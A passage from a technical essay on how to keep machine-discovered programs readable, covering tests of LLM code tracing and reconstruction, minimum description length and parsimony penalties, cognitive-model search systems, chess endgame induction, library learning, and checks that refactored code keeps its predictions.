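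Gemini predicted the final values correctly for 73% of the random programs, which had a median length of 794 lines. On much shorter programs adapted by people, it was right at least 93% of the time. But when it had to list every step of those short programs, with the formal rule applied and the values at each step, at most 35% of its lists were entirely correct. The figure is low partly because the test is strict, since a model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time will produce a perfect list only 36% of the time.

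Thimmaiah and colleagues also changed the rules of the language, for example by making `+` subtract and `−` add. They stated the new rules in full, so a reader who followed them would have done as well as before. On the random programs, Gemini's accuracy dropped from 69% to 39% with one way of writing the rules and to 26% with another, so its tracing depended partly on what the symbols usually mean. This matters less for a code hypothesis in ordinary Python, where those meanings are correct.

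Arvan and colleagues found that the time people take to trace a program reflects its difficulty. Tracing is therefore more informative when people do it than when a computer does, because a computer that traces a thousand lines without trouble doesn't show how difficult they are.

### What each test can detect

The three kinds of test would give different results for the same program. The table shows the expected results for four code hypotheses. The last is a standard formula that calculates the day of the week from a date, using terms such as `13*(m+1)//5`.

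| Program | A person uses it from memory | A model rebuilds it from a short description | A model traces one run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The loop that computes n² | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A table of 1,000 results with no pattern | No | No | Yes |
| A printed network with 20,000 fitted weights | No | No | Yes, with enough time |
| The formula for the day of the week | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

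Tracing doesn't distinguish between any of these programs. Reconstruction singles out the two whose behaviour can be described in a few words, but the model can rebuild the weekday program just by recognising the task. A person who has read the weekday formula may know what it calculates without knowing where the 13 comes from, and a trial with people would reveal this only if it included a question about the 13.

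Safety auditors have to notice when a program is wrong, and these tests measure that indirectly at best. If a program for the chess-like game lacks the tiebreak rule, a language model can still trace it correctly and rebuild it exactly, because both tests use the program's own behaviour as the right answer. A trial of Michie's kind uses the real game, so people who have learned the faulty program perfectly will lose points. But a low score could mean either that the program is bad or that people failed to understand it.

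A more direct test would be to put mistakes into code hypotheses and count how many of the mistakes readers find. Hofmeister and colleagues did this with short pieces of ordinary code in their study of variable names. Readers of a code hypothesis would also need to know the real rules, as Aguilar Martín did when checking programs for the tiebreak.

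## Preferring simpler programs during the search

A search for a code hypothesis can produce thousands of candidate programs, far too many to test on readers. Designers who want a readable result therefore add a simplicity pressure, which is any penalty, selection rule or instruction that favours simpler programs during the search. Some systems measure simplicity by counting bits or lines, some count fitted numbers, and some let a language model judge it.

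### Minimum description length

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed the principle of minimum description length in 1978. Suppose someone has to send a set of observations D to a colleague in as few bits as possible. The message can begin with a hypothesis H that predicts most of the observations, followed by corrections for the ones it gets wrong. The principle is to pick the hypothesis that makes the whole message shortest:

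choose H to minimise L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits, and L(D | H) is the length of the corrections. A very simple hypothesis needs many corrections, while a lookup table needs none but is itself long.

If a 200-bit rule correctly predicts 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no observations, the corrections must state how many exceptions there are and which ones. The number of exceptions lies between 0 and 1,000, so stating it takes log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten observations out of 1,000, so identifying the ten exceptions takes log₂ of that number, or about 78 bits.

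A rival program adds a special case to the rule for each of the ten exceptions. If each special case takes 60 bits of code, the rival is 800 bits long. Alternatively, a single extra rule of 60 bits might explain all ten, as the icy patch did in the corridor.

| Hypothesis | Program | Corrections | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rule alone | 200 bits | 10 + 78 bits | 288 bits |
| The rule and ten special cases | 800 bits | 10 bits, to state that there are no exceptions | 810 bits |
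| The rule and one extra rule that covers all ten | 260 bits | 10 bits | 270 bits |

The rule alone easily beats the program with special cases, but the extra rule saves more bits than it adds. To do so, it would need to cover at least nine of the ten exceptions, since covering eight would save only 59 bits.

Choosing the rule alone fits the record less well but is just as faithful, because the program still predicts exactly what its text specifies. WorldCoder would make the opposite choice because it searches for a program that reproduces the whole record.

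The formula for weighing theories in Scientist AI favours the same hypothesis. It gives the greatest weight to the theory with the smallest L(T) − log₂ P(D | T), where −log₂ P(D | T) is the number of bits an ideal code needs for the data once the theory is known.

The principle does not distinguish noise from rare rules that matter. In the chess-like game, the tiebreak decided 2.5% of random games. If coding the tiebreak took 60 bits, listing the affected games as exceptions would take fewer bits until the record contained more than 300 random games. On a smaller record, the principle would favour a program without the tiebreak. That program is shorter and easier to read, but a planner that uses it loses more games.

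### Penalising length

Researchers in genetic programming, where random changes make programs bloat, use a simpler penalty called parsimony pressure. The search ranks programs by

adjusted score = f − c × ℓ

where f measures fit, ℓ is the program's length, and c is a constant. Suppose a program with 20 nodes in its syntax tree has a fit of 0.90, and one with 100 nodes has a fit of 0.93. If c is 0.0001, the longer program wins by 0.920 to 0.898. If c is 0.001, the shorter one wins by 0.88 to 0.83. They tie when c is 0.03/80, or 0.000375.

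Parsimony pressure requires choosing a constant, c, that sets how much a program's length counts against its fit. If c is too small, the programs still bloat, and if it is too large, the search settles on tiny programs that predict badly. Minimum description length needs no such constant because it measures both fit and length in bits.

The search can also set c for itself. To keep longer programs from leaving more descendants, it can recalculate c in every generation as

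c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ)

The covariance between length and adjusted score is Cov(ℓ, f) − c × Var(ℓ). Setting c to Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ) makes this covariance zero, so selection no longer favours longer programs on average.

A gentler method compares programs by fit and uses length only to break ties. This removes code that does nothing, such as the 90 useless instructions in the earlier example. But a program can still grow by any amount if that improves its fit even slightly.

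Some searches favour short programs without an explicit penalty on length. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to modify programs that generate mathematical objects, and keeps the best programs. One program only a few lines long generates a set of more than 200,000 vectors. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* argues that FunSearch implicitly encourages concise programs, because most problems of interest have a structure that a program can exploit. Human and animal behaviour may have less structure of this kind.

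### Counting parameters but not code

Psychologists write programs called cognitive models to predict people's choices. Such a program usually has parameters, which are numbers that the researcher fits separately for each person. A common one is the learning rate, which sets how strongly a new reward changes later choices. To stop models from accumulating parameters, researchers often compare them by the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

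BIC = k ln n − 2 ln P

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of observations, and P is the probability the model gives the observations at the best-fitting parameter values. A lower BIC is better. An extra parameter improves the BIC only if it makes the observations more than √n times as probable, which is more than ten times for a person with 100 recorded choices.

Dividing the BIC by 2 ln 2 turns it into a number of bits, (k/2) log₂ n − log₂ P. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the corrections, as in minimum description length. The first is roughly the number needed to write down the parameters as precisely as the data allow. The BIC has no term for the program's text. The corridor program and its obfuscated version have no fitted parameters and make the same predictions, so they have the same BIC. A lookup table with a thousand entries has no fitted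 parameters either, and a constant that a language model types directly into the code adds nothing to the first term.

*Generating Computational Cognitive Models* (2025) describes GeCCo, a system that uses the BIC as feedback. In each of ten rounds, a language model writes three cognitive models and receives their BIC scores before it writes the next three.

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents DisCo, a system that also minimises the BIC and adds two components. One of them, the Cleaner, searches for parameters that are strongly correlated with each other or barely differ between people. It then prompts the language model to remove or merge them, and keeps the simpler program if its BIC is about as good.

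The Validator rejects programs that give different outputs for the same input, and programs that use the choice they are supposed to predict or anything that happened later. To check for the use of later data, it corrupts that data and confirms that the earlier predictions stay the same. A preference for simpler programs can't replace these checks, because a program that just returns the recorded choice is very short, has no parameters and predicts perfectly.

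Kwon and colleagues switched the two components on and off in a planning task with 548 participants. They started some searches from a simple model that learns only from rewards and others from a hybrid model that also plans ahead. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the BIC over five runs, for participants whose data the search had not used. The original models scored 257.9 and 255.2.

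| Cleaner | Validator | BIC, simple start | BIC, hybrid start | Accepted programs with inconsistent outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On | On | 221.2 ± 1.8 | 221.3 ± 2.8 | 0% |
| Off | On | 218.1 ± 3.2 | 222.3 ± 4.1 | 0% |
| On | Off | 199.4 ± 38.1 | 195.1 ± 33.3 | 14.3% and 6.8% |
| Off | Off | 158.4 ± 65.5 | 224.5 ± 3.5 | 17.8% and 6.7% |

The lowest scores in the table come from searches without the Validator, where cheating can produce an excellent BIC. Kwon and colleagues credit the Cleaner with keeping the search stable, but judging by these scores, the Validator contributes more. The scores hardly varied when the Validator was on, with or without the Cleaner, but they varied widely with the Cleaner alone.

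Asking for simplicity also had little effect. When Kwon and colleagues deleted the request for parsimony from the prompt, the average BIC rose from 221.2 to 224.6, about as much as it varied between runs. The experiment did not test whether the programs became longer or harder to read.

Some of DisCo's models do offer a clear idea. In a learning task, participants chose among three options, and the best option changed every 15 trials. The standard model has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, whereas DisCo's best model has a single learning rate and lets the value of unchosen options fade. It therefore predicts that the longer people have ignored an option, the more slowly they return to it once it becomes the best.

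Kwon and colleagues also compared fitted parameters with participants' age and IQ. In three example runs of the planning task, the parameter for planning ahead tended to be lower in older people (correlations of −0.19 to −0.23) and higher in people with a higher IQ (0.12 to 0.19). These correlations are weak, but they suggest that the parameter measures something real.

### Searching for fit and simplicity together

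CogFunSearch applies FunSearch to cognitive models. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used it to evolve programs that predict how people, rats and fruit flies choose between options with changing rewards. They selected the final programs mostly for accuracy, and these programs predicted choices better than the best hand-written model for each species.

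Castro and colleagues describe the programs as easy to interpret. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Automated discovery of interpretable cognitive programs underlying reward-guided behavior*, a conference abstract about the rats alone, where they report that some programs were hard to parse while others offered intriguing insights. One would expect mixed results from a search that mainly rewards fit.

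Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, made simplicity a second goal of the search. They studied rock-paper-scissors against 15 computer opponents with exploitable habits. They took 129,087 choices by 411 people from an existing dataset, then had four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 (both since superseded), make 90,000 choices each under similar conditions.

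For each kind of player, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, evolved Python programs that predict the next move. It scored them on Halstead effort and on fit, the geometric mean of the probabilities that a program gives to the player's actual moves. The BIC would not have helped because, as Wang and colleagues point out, all their programs had the same number of parameters and the same amount of data, and so would have received the same penalty.

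The three baselines for the best-fitting programs were random guessing (which gives a fit of 1/3), a model from behavioural game theory that learns from the history of play, and a neural network. The programs predicted all five kinds of player significantly better than the game-theory model. They matched the neural network at predicting people and the smallest language model, GPT OSS 120B, and beat it on the other three.

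For interpretation, however, Wang and colleagues chose simpler programs. They started with the Pareto front, the set of programs that no other program beats on one goal without losing on the other. They then selected the program with the lowest Halstead effort among those whose fit was within 0.005 of the best. The table illustrates this rule with made-up numbers.

| Program | Fit | Halstead effort | On the Pareto front | Within 0.005 of the best fit |
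| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.480 | 90,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Q | 0.478 | 30,000 | Yes | Yes |
| R | 0.476 | 12,000 | Yes | Yes |
| S | 0.474 | 20,000 | No, R is better on both | No |
| T | 0.470 | 4,000 | Yes | No |

The rule selects R. The margin is a matter of judgement, since 0.001 would select P and 0.011 would select T.

Minimum description length is much less strict with large datasets. Raising the fit from 0.475 to 0.480 saves log₂(0.480/0.475), or about 0.015 bits, per choice. Over 129,087 choices, that saves about 1,950 bits, so the principle would allow up to about 240 characters of extra code for the improvement. Ten times as much data would allow ten times as much extra code, even though readers would have no more time to read it. A fixed margin like Wang and colleagues' does not loosen as the data grow.

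All five selected programs estimate how well each move has paid off and keep a record of the opponent's habits. They differ mainly in the size of that record:

- The programs for people and for GPT OSS 120B count how often the opponent has played each move, which takes three numbers.
- The programs for the two Gemini models count how often each move followed each previous move, which takes a 3 × 3 table.
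- The program for GPT-5.1 uses a 3 × 3 × 3 table.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models win more often than people because they track more complicated patterns. The researchers present the programs as hypotheses and do not claim that players think this way.

The selection rule could have produced part of this difference. Because the human program describes average behaviour, a 3 × 3 table might improve its fit by less than 0.005 if only some people notice sequences, and the rule would then discard the table. But the win rates independently support Wang and colleagues' conclusion. Against two of the more complex opponents, people won about as often as they would by chance, while the stronger language models did better.

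LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) controlled for a similar bias in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. Their system edits the correct program for a visual puzzle until it reproduces a person's wrong answer. Because the system deletes unused lines and can never make a program longer, they also ran it on correct answers. On one set of puzzles, programs became 19.1% shorter on average for wrong answers and 5.2% shorter for correct ones. The method alone does not explain the difference of 13.9 percentage points, which suggests that people oversimplify. For rock-paper-scissors, a similar control would run the search on simulated players who do track sequences and check whether the selected program still has the larger table.

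### Telling an agent to simplify

A coding agent can also be instructed to simplify its program. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) built an agent that works much like WorldCoder, for a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Before play continues, a controller repeatedly tells the agent to refactor its program, which means reorganising the code without changing its behaviour, and in particular to replace special cases with shared rules. Rodionov calls this a practical stand-in for minimum description length, because the system never calculates a length.

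The games' official score combines the number of levels completed with the number of actions taken relative to a human beginner. On the 25 public games, the agent averaged 58.12% with GPT-5.5 and fully solved 15 games. With GPT-5.4, it averaged 41.29% and fully solved eight. These results, published in May 2026, do not isolate the effect of refactoring, because the agent received the refactoring instructions in every run.

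Two of the four agents in Rodionov's July study differed only in the prompts to simplify. Early in a game, the controller sent one light prompt at a time. Later it sent four in a row, three about the world model and one about the planning code.

| Language model and reasoning effort | Score without the prompts | Score with the prompts | Increase in computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high | 33.5 | 30.6 | 1.9 times |
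| GPT-5.4, extra high | 44.7 | 53.1 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 51.2 | 58.4 | 2.6 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 69.7 | 73.1 | 2.2 times |

The prompts helped in three settings and hurt in the weakest one. Rodionov had expected that repeated refactoring might damage a model the agent had not yet worked out properly. The agent played each game only once per setting, and results for a single game can vary greatly, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

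The four extra prompts also make the agent spend more time thinking about the game, which might improve its score even if the code became no simpler. A fairer comparison would give the other version the same number of extra prompts on a different subject. Even then, a clear gain in score would not show that a person could read the agent's program.

A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all 183 levels while keeping only a written description of each game, with no prompts to simplify. The games were public before its release, so it may have seen them in training.

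### From a low score to a reader's understanding

None of these studies tested how well outside readers understood the programs. Wang and colleagues treat Halstead effort as a measure of interpretability and give their own explanations of the selected programs. That is a weak basis for claims about other readers, because such metrics predicted understanding poorly in the study by Scalabrino and colleagues.

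The closest evidence comes from DataDIVER, a successor to CogFunSearch. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, applied it to five datasets on people, rats, flies and monkeys. The first stage of the search rewards only fit. The second starts from the first stage's Pareto front and rewards simplicity, but rejects any program whose fit falls below a set floor. Kasenberg and colleagues set the floors at 50%, 75% and 90% of the way from the best hand-written model's fit to the best discovered program's fit, then read the resulting programs.

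| Floor | Halstead effort compared with the program selected only for fit | The researchers' own verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (selected only for fit) | 100% | Repetitive, very long and hard to interpret |
| 90% | 30% | Often not fully understandable |
| 75% | 14% | Fully understandable with moderate effort |
| 50% | 9.8% | Readily understandable |

The verdicts improve as Halstead effort falls, which is some support for using effort as a guide when the differences are large. The text shrinks less than the effort does. If a program's vocabulary stays the same, effort grows with the square of its length, so a program with a tenth of the effort may still have a third of the text. The programs selected only for fit had 12.7 times the effort of the hand-written models but 2.7 times as many lines.

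The readers were also specialists judging their own system's output. A language model had rewritten nearly all the simplified programs for clarity before the specialists read them, so low effort was not the only difference between these programs and those selected for fit.

Even these readers initially misread one group of programs, which predicted how people choose repeatedly among four options that pay different numbers of points. Kasenberg and colleagues first thought that each reward gradually adjusted the value of the chosen option. They then used software to remove or replace individual operations and measure the loss of fit. They found that the predictions did not depend on the gradual adjustment in the code, and that the newest reward could simply overwrite the old value.

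Another discovery is better evidence of understanding, because Kasenberg and colleagues used a mechanism in the programs to make a prediction that was largely right. In two of the simplified programs, the habit of repeating a choice disappears as soon as the person chooses something else once. The researchers inferred that when people switch once after a long run of the same choice, a longer run should make them less likely to switch back. Standard models predict the opposite. In the recorded data, the chance of switching back rose with the length of the run up to five choices and then began to fall.

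## Restructuring a program without changing its predictions

Kasenberg and colleagues lost some fit in the cognitive models they could read. Refactoring loses none, because it doesn't change the program's behaviour. Rodionov's agents refactored during the search, but a person or a machine can also wait until the predictions are settled and then look for a clearer program that makes the same ones. An early and thorough comparison of clear and unclear programs that give identical answers comes from chess endgames, where a computer can work out the right answer for every position.

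### A correct tree that baffled chess experts

In the late 1970s Ross Quinlan developed ID3, a program that learns a decision tree from solved examples. Each example lists some attributes and the right answer. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, illustrates it with the decision whether to use an umbrella. The attributes are the weather (wet, dry or blustery), whether the person is sheltered, and whether the person is already soaked. The answer is "yes" for only one of the 12 combinations, when the weather is wet and the person is neither sheltered nor already soaked.

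ID3 begins with the attribute that leaves the least uncertainty about the answer. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of examples with each answer. One "yes" among 12 examples gives an entropy of 0.41 bits. Dividing the examples by weather puts the "yes" in a group of four and lowers the average entropy to 0.27 bits. Dividing them by shelter or by soaking puts it in a group of six and lowers the average only to 0.33 bits. ID3 therefore tests the weather first, then repeats the calculation in any group that still has mixed answers.

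```
weather?
    dry or blustery: no umbrella
    wet: sheltered?
        yes: no umbrella
        no: already soaked?
            yes: no umbrella
            no: use the umbrella
```

When there are too many examples to handle at once, ID3 grows a tree from a small sample and looks for examples among the rest that the tree gets wrong. It adds some of these to the sample and grows a new tree, repeating until no errors remain. If two examples have the same attribute values but different answers, no tree can fit both, and somebody has to supply an attribute that distinguishes them.

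In chess, the attributes are facts about a position, such as whether the rook attacks the king. For one endgame, ID3 learned from the complete set of positions and produced a tree that was entirely correct and quick to run, but chess experts could not understand it. Donald Michie wrote that the experts experienced "just a total blackout" rather than a few glimmers of sense in a large obscure structure. In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Gaines takes this remark from Quinlan.

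Such programs miss what Michie calls the human window. In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program that played king and queen against king and rook by looking up its moves. Its table covered all four million positions, as Michie (1985) recounts in *Human Window on the World*. Using such a table takes almost no calculation, but nobody could memorise it. A program that searches many moves ahead may have rules that fit on a page, but a person can't do the calculation. The human window lies between these extremes, where a person can both remember the rules and apply them. The cognitive window of Ai and colleagues, described earlier, is a later attempt to quantify a similar idea.

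A program can be small and quick to apply but still hard to understand. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie describes a correct ID3 tree with only 83 nodes as "an end-game theory for Martians". The tree fits on a page, and a reader follows a single path through it to reach an answer. But ID3 chooses each test for how well it separates the remaining examples, so the tests along a path may not form a reason a chess player would give.

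### Dividing the problem into named parts

Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett addressed unreadability with structured induction, in which an expert divides the problem into named sub-concepts and ID3 learns a small tree for each.

Shapiro's harder test was an endgame in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. It is White's move, and the program has to decide whether White can force a win. There are 209,718 legal positions, of which White wins 129,825. Shapiro knew of no chess book that covered this endgame, and the chess masters he consulted doubted that anyone could write down complete rules for it.

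The division starts from the observation that White wins unless something delays the pawn. Black's rook might attack the king and the new queen at once, for example, or White's king might be standing on the square that the pawn needs. The expert lists such considerations, and a programmer codes the simple ones directly, ideally in no more than a screenful each. The expert divides the others further. ID3 then works from the bottom up, learning a tree for each sub-concept from the expert's examples, and each finished tree becomes a single test in the tree above it. Shapiro allowed no tree more than seven attributes. The top tree amounts to this program:

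```python
def white_wins(position):
    if rook_can_be_captured_safely(position):
        return True
    return not (simple_delay_to_queening(position)
                or black_controls_queening_square(position)
                or white_king_in_stalemate(position)
                or good_delayed_skewer_threat(position))
```

The first and last functions in the brackets are themselves learned trees. (A skewer attacks two pieces in a line, so that when the front one moves, the attacker captures the one behind it.)

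Shapiro and two students built the first version in four person-weeks. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish chess champion, then supplied examples designed to break it, and this stage, including the repairs, took another six person-weeks. Shapiro counted the remaining errors later, once he had a database of the right answers.

| Version | Examples so far | Positions wrong, out of 209,718 |
| --- | --- | --- |
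| 1 | 101 | 1,918 |
| 2 | 181 | 227 |
| 3 | 261 | 69 |
| 4 | 364 | 15 |

Correcting the last 15 errors took less than two hours. The program could print a commentary on any position, listing each question in plain words with its answer, so a reader could see which sub-concept had failed. According to Shapiro, errors of similar subtlety had previously taken about twenty times as long to fix. This is good evidence that somebody could work with the program, but that person had helped to build it and could now use the database to find exactly which positions were wrong.

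The finished program has nine trees with a total of 108 nodes. (Gaines counts 122 in the version from Shapiro's later book.) Shapiro also used ID3 to grow 50 single trees from the same basic attributes. All 50 were completely correct, and they averaged 95.6 nodes. Their memory use multiplied by running time was also 15.5% lower. The readable program is therefore slightly longer and less efficient than the unreadable ones, but it has named sub-concepts.

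Those sub-concepts contain knowledge that is missing from the examples. With them, ID3 needed only 61 well-chosen examples to learn the whole endgame. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the division into parts, its trees classified only 72% of positions correctly on average, compared with about 62% for always answering "won". A tool that restructures a finished program has to find such concepts in the program or get them from elsewhere.

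The evidence that other people understood the result is thin. Shapiro rated the single trees "poor" for compatibility with the human brain and the structured program "excellent", but this was his own judgement. Kopec compared three formats for the commentary and preferred the shortest. Michie reports that endgame specialists who questioned the system felt afterwards that it surpassed their grasp of the endgame. Michie's later standard of ultra-strong learning would require a test of what readers had learned, and nobody ran one.

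In Shapiro's other endgame, king and pawn against king, the database was available from the start, and the researchers often changed the code behind an attribute to fix a single wrong answer. The trees stayed simple, but Shapiro found that the attributes had become cumbersome and "internally opaque".

### Rules with exceptions

Gaines found Shapiro's nine trees fairly difficult to understand, even separately. In 1995 he tried a different layout, in which a general rule comes first, followed by its exceptions and any exceptions to those. His program for learning such rules is called Induct.

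His small example is one of Quinlan's endgames, king and rook against king and knight. The task is to decide, for each of 647 cases, whether the side with the knight is safe or lost. ID3's tree has 20 endpoints, and a standard conversion turns it into 15 rules. Induct's version, written here as Python, gives the same answer in every case. Distances range from 1 to 3.

```python
answer = "safe"                                # final for 603 cases
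if (in_line and rook_attacks_king and rook_attacks_knight
        and (king_to_knight == 3 or knight_to_white_king == 1)):
    answer = "lost"                            # final for 30 cases
    if king_to_rook == 1:
        answer = "safe"                        # final for 10 cases
        if rook_to_white_king == 1:
            answer = "lost"                    # final for 4 cases
```

A reader can stop early and still predict most cases correctly. The first line alone is right in 613 of the 647 cases. Adding the first exception brings the total to 637, the second to 643 and the third to 647. A reader who stops partway through ID3's tree has no answer for the branches below that point.

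Gaines then applied Induct to the a7 endgame, where the 209,718 positions produce only 3,196 different combinations of attributes. He replaced each of Shapiro's nine trees with a short set of rules and exceptions, then merged the nine sets into one by eliminating the intermediate concepts. The merge required him to add conditions to several rules, because a rule that had applied only inside one sub-problem could now interfere with another.

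Finally, Gaines ran Induct on the 3,196 combinations without the sub-concepts. The result was about as simple as the merged version, and its main rules were largely the same. Gaines concludes that a person could absorb it, but reports no test with readers. The less common exceptions matched the experts' concepts only loosely, and Gaines left them for chess experts to examine. Experts also still had to supply the attributes, which define what counts as a threat or a safe capture.

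A machine can propose sub-concepts too. Gaines mentions that Stephen Muggleton had earlier reconstructed the same endgame using his system Duce, which restructured the rules under a person's control. Duce produced a correct solution with 13 sub-problems, much faster than Shapiro's original work.

### Moving repeated code into a library

Modern systems also look for useful parts inside existing programs. Library learning finds code that recurs in one or more programs, moves it into a function, and replaces each occurrence with a call to that function.

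The usual guide is description length. Suppose a fragment of 40 tokens occurs six times, for a total of 240 tokens. Defining it once as a function takes 45 tokens and each call takes 6, so the new total is 45 + 6 × 6 = 81. With u uses, the saving is 34u − 45 tokens, so the function shortens the program if it is used at least twice. A larger function saves more per use but fits fewer places, so the system has to search for fragments that are both large and common. These include fragments that differ in a few details, which become the function's inputs.

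DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, alternates between solving small programming tasks and finding code that its solutions share. It adds the shared code to a library that it uses to solve harder tasks. Because two programs may contain the same idea in different forms, DreamCoder also searches through many equivalent ways of writing each solution, which is slow. Stitch, published in 2023, searches directly for the functions that would shorten the programs most, and runs thousands of times faster.

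Neither system gives its functions meaningful names. A reader who meets `fn_17` has to study its definition, and if that calls `fn_9` and `fn_4`, their definitions too. The program gets shorter, but the reader has to look in more places to understand it. *LILO* (2023) addresses this by combining Stitch with a language model that writes a name and a description for each new function. The names also helped the system, because the language model used the functions better in new programs when their purpose was stated.

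*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) tested whether people prefer the code with the shortest description, using 19 problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks. For each problem, the Librarian system produced two refactorings, each with three rewritten programs and a library of shared functions. Both versions passed all the tests. The pairs included the refactorings with the highest and lowest perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Four people then chose the version they preferred. Description length matched their choices best, and token count was a reasonable substitute.

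The four judges had helped write the paper, though they did not know the versions' scores when they chose. They made at most 76 choices, and the pairs included extreme versions, which are presumably easier to tell apart than two similar ones. The study also measured preference rather than understanding, and Arvan and colleagues found with Java methods that people's ratings can be a poor guide to how well they understand code. The result is still encouraging for library learning, because these programmers tended to prefer versions with lower values of the quantity that such systems minimise.

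### Checking that nothing has changed

A refactored hypothesis is useful only if it still makes the original predictions. The simplest check is to run both versions on many inputs and compare the results. This is easier than testing the hypothesis itself, because the old program can produce an answer for any situation a tester invents with almost no effort, while recorded experience covers only what happened.

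Random inputs can still miss a rare disagreement, just as random games missed the tiebreak in Aguilar Martín's chess-like game. A million random inputs have about a 95% chance of revealing a disagreement that affects three inputs in a million, but only a 0.1% chance of revealing one that affects one in a billion.

Sometimes a computer can compare the programs on every possible input. A corridor with ten positions has 10 places for the player, 10 for the box, 2 directions and 2¹⁰ arrangements of walls, which makes 204,800 inputs. A computer can run through these in seconds, and there are about as many in the a7 endgame. But the number of inputs grows quickly. A 10 × 10 grid whose cells each have four possible states has 4¹⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

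Exhaustive comparison also depends on the right reference. Shapiro's database once listed a position as a win for White, although promoting the pawn there leads to a draw by stalemate. Comparing the database with the learned program exposed the mistake. If the program had been a refactoring of the database, it would have contained the same mistake, and the comparison would not have exposed it.

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The loop from the section on readers adds up the first n odd numbers, and the expression `n * n` could replace it. After j rounds, `total` is j² and `k` is 2j + 1. The next round adds `k` to `total`, giving j² + 2j + 1 = (j + 1)², so the pattern continues. The loop stops after n rounds with `total` equal to n², so the two versions agree for every whole number from zero upwards.

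The loop and `n * n` do not agree for negative numbers. Given −3, the loop never starts and the function returns 0, while `n * n` is 9. A proof therefore holds only for the inputs it assumes, and someone has to confirm that the program will never receive any others. The proof also depends on an accurate account of how the computer behaves. In ordinary arithmetic, how additions are grouped makes no difference, but in Python `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. If the program then checks whether the sum is above 0.6, regrouping the additions changes the prediction.

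Software can prove many pairs of programs equivalent, but no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair. A practical compromise is to refactor in small steps of known kinds, such as renaming a variable or moving repeated code into a function, and to check each step separately.

These methods all compare the new version with the old one. If the original hypothesis lacks the tiebreak rule, a perfect refactoring lacks it too, although a reader may notice the omission more easily.

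### Names need a separate check

Equivalence checks ignore the meaning of names, so they can't detect a misleading one. For example, a tool might find repeated code in a program about the corridor, move it into a function, and ask a language model for a name. A misleading name wouldn't change whether the program passes the check.

```python
def is_free(cell, walls, box):
    return cell in walls or cell == box
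```

The function returns `True` when the cell is occupied, although its name means the opposite. The refactored program makes the same predictions as the original because every call uses the result as the code it replaced did. A proof of equivalence would therefore succeed, but a reader who trusts the name would misunderstand every line that contains it.

One way to test a function's name is to show a person or a language model only the name and description, have them predict the results for a few inputs, and compare the predictions with the real results. Here, a reader would expect `is_free(3, {3}, 5)` to be `False` because there is a wall at 3, so this test would expose the mistake. Eghbali and colleagues' reconstruction method is stricter because the language model has to write the whole function again from its description.

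Shapiro's method reduces the problem by starting with the name. The expert decides that "delayed skewer" is a useful concept and then supplies examples until the tree matches it. In LILO, the language model has to find a name for code that already exists. Some fragments save space only because the same symbols happen to occur together, and these may have no good name.

A program can give the right answer for the wrong reason even when experts have named its parts. Shapiro had an attribute for checkmate, but in two positions where White was checkmated, the sub-concepts for a king in check and a king on the pawn's promotion square had already produced the correct "not won", so the commentary would have given the wrong explanation. Shapiro suggested letting experts impose rules on the order of the tests, for example that checkmate must always appear.

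### A proof of 17 million lines

A recent case from mathematics shows how far restructuring can go. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's language model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was a program in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. It was correct but far too long for anyone to read, and only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained comments. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objected that the question in mathematics is why something is true and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

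Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions. Claude wrote the code and documentation, while the researchers gave directions and suggestions. The figures come from ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* and heise online's *Riemann hypothesis*.

| Version | Lines of code | Lines including comments and blanks | Files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | about 15 million | 17.4 million | about 175,000 |
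| Readable | about 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
| Compact | about 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

ITHome reports that Sernau replaced defined terms with their definitions, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument. Steps from separate files now stood side by side, so he could simplify across the old boundaries before packing the result into new definitions. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Deleting unused code would not have achieved the same result. A volunteer project that tried it could remove only about 8% of the original, and its trimmed version never ran successfully.

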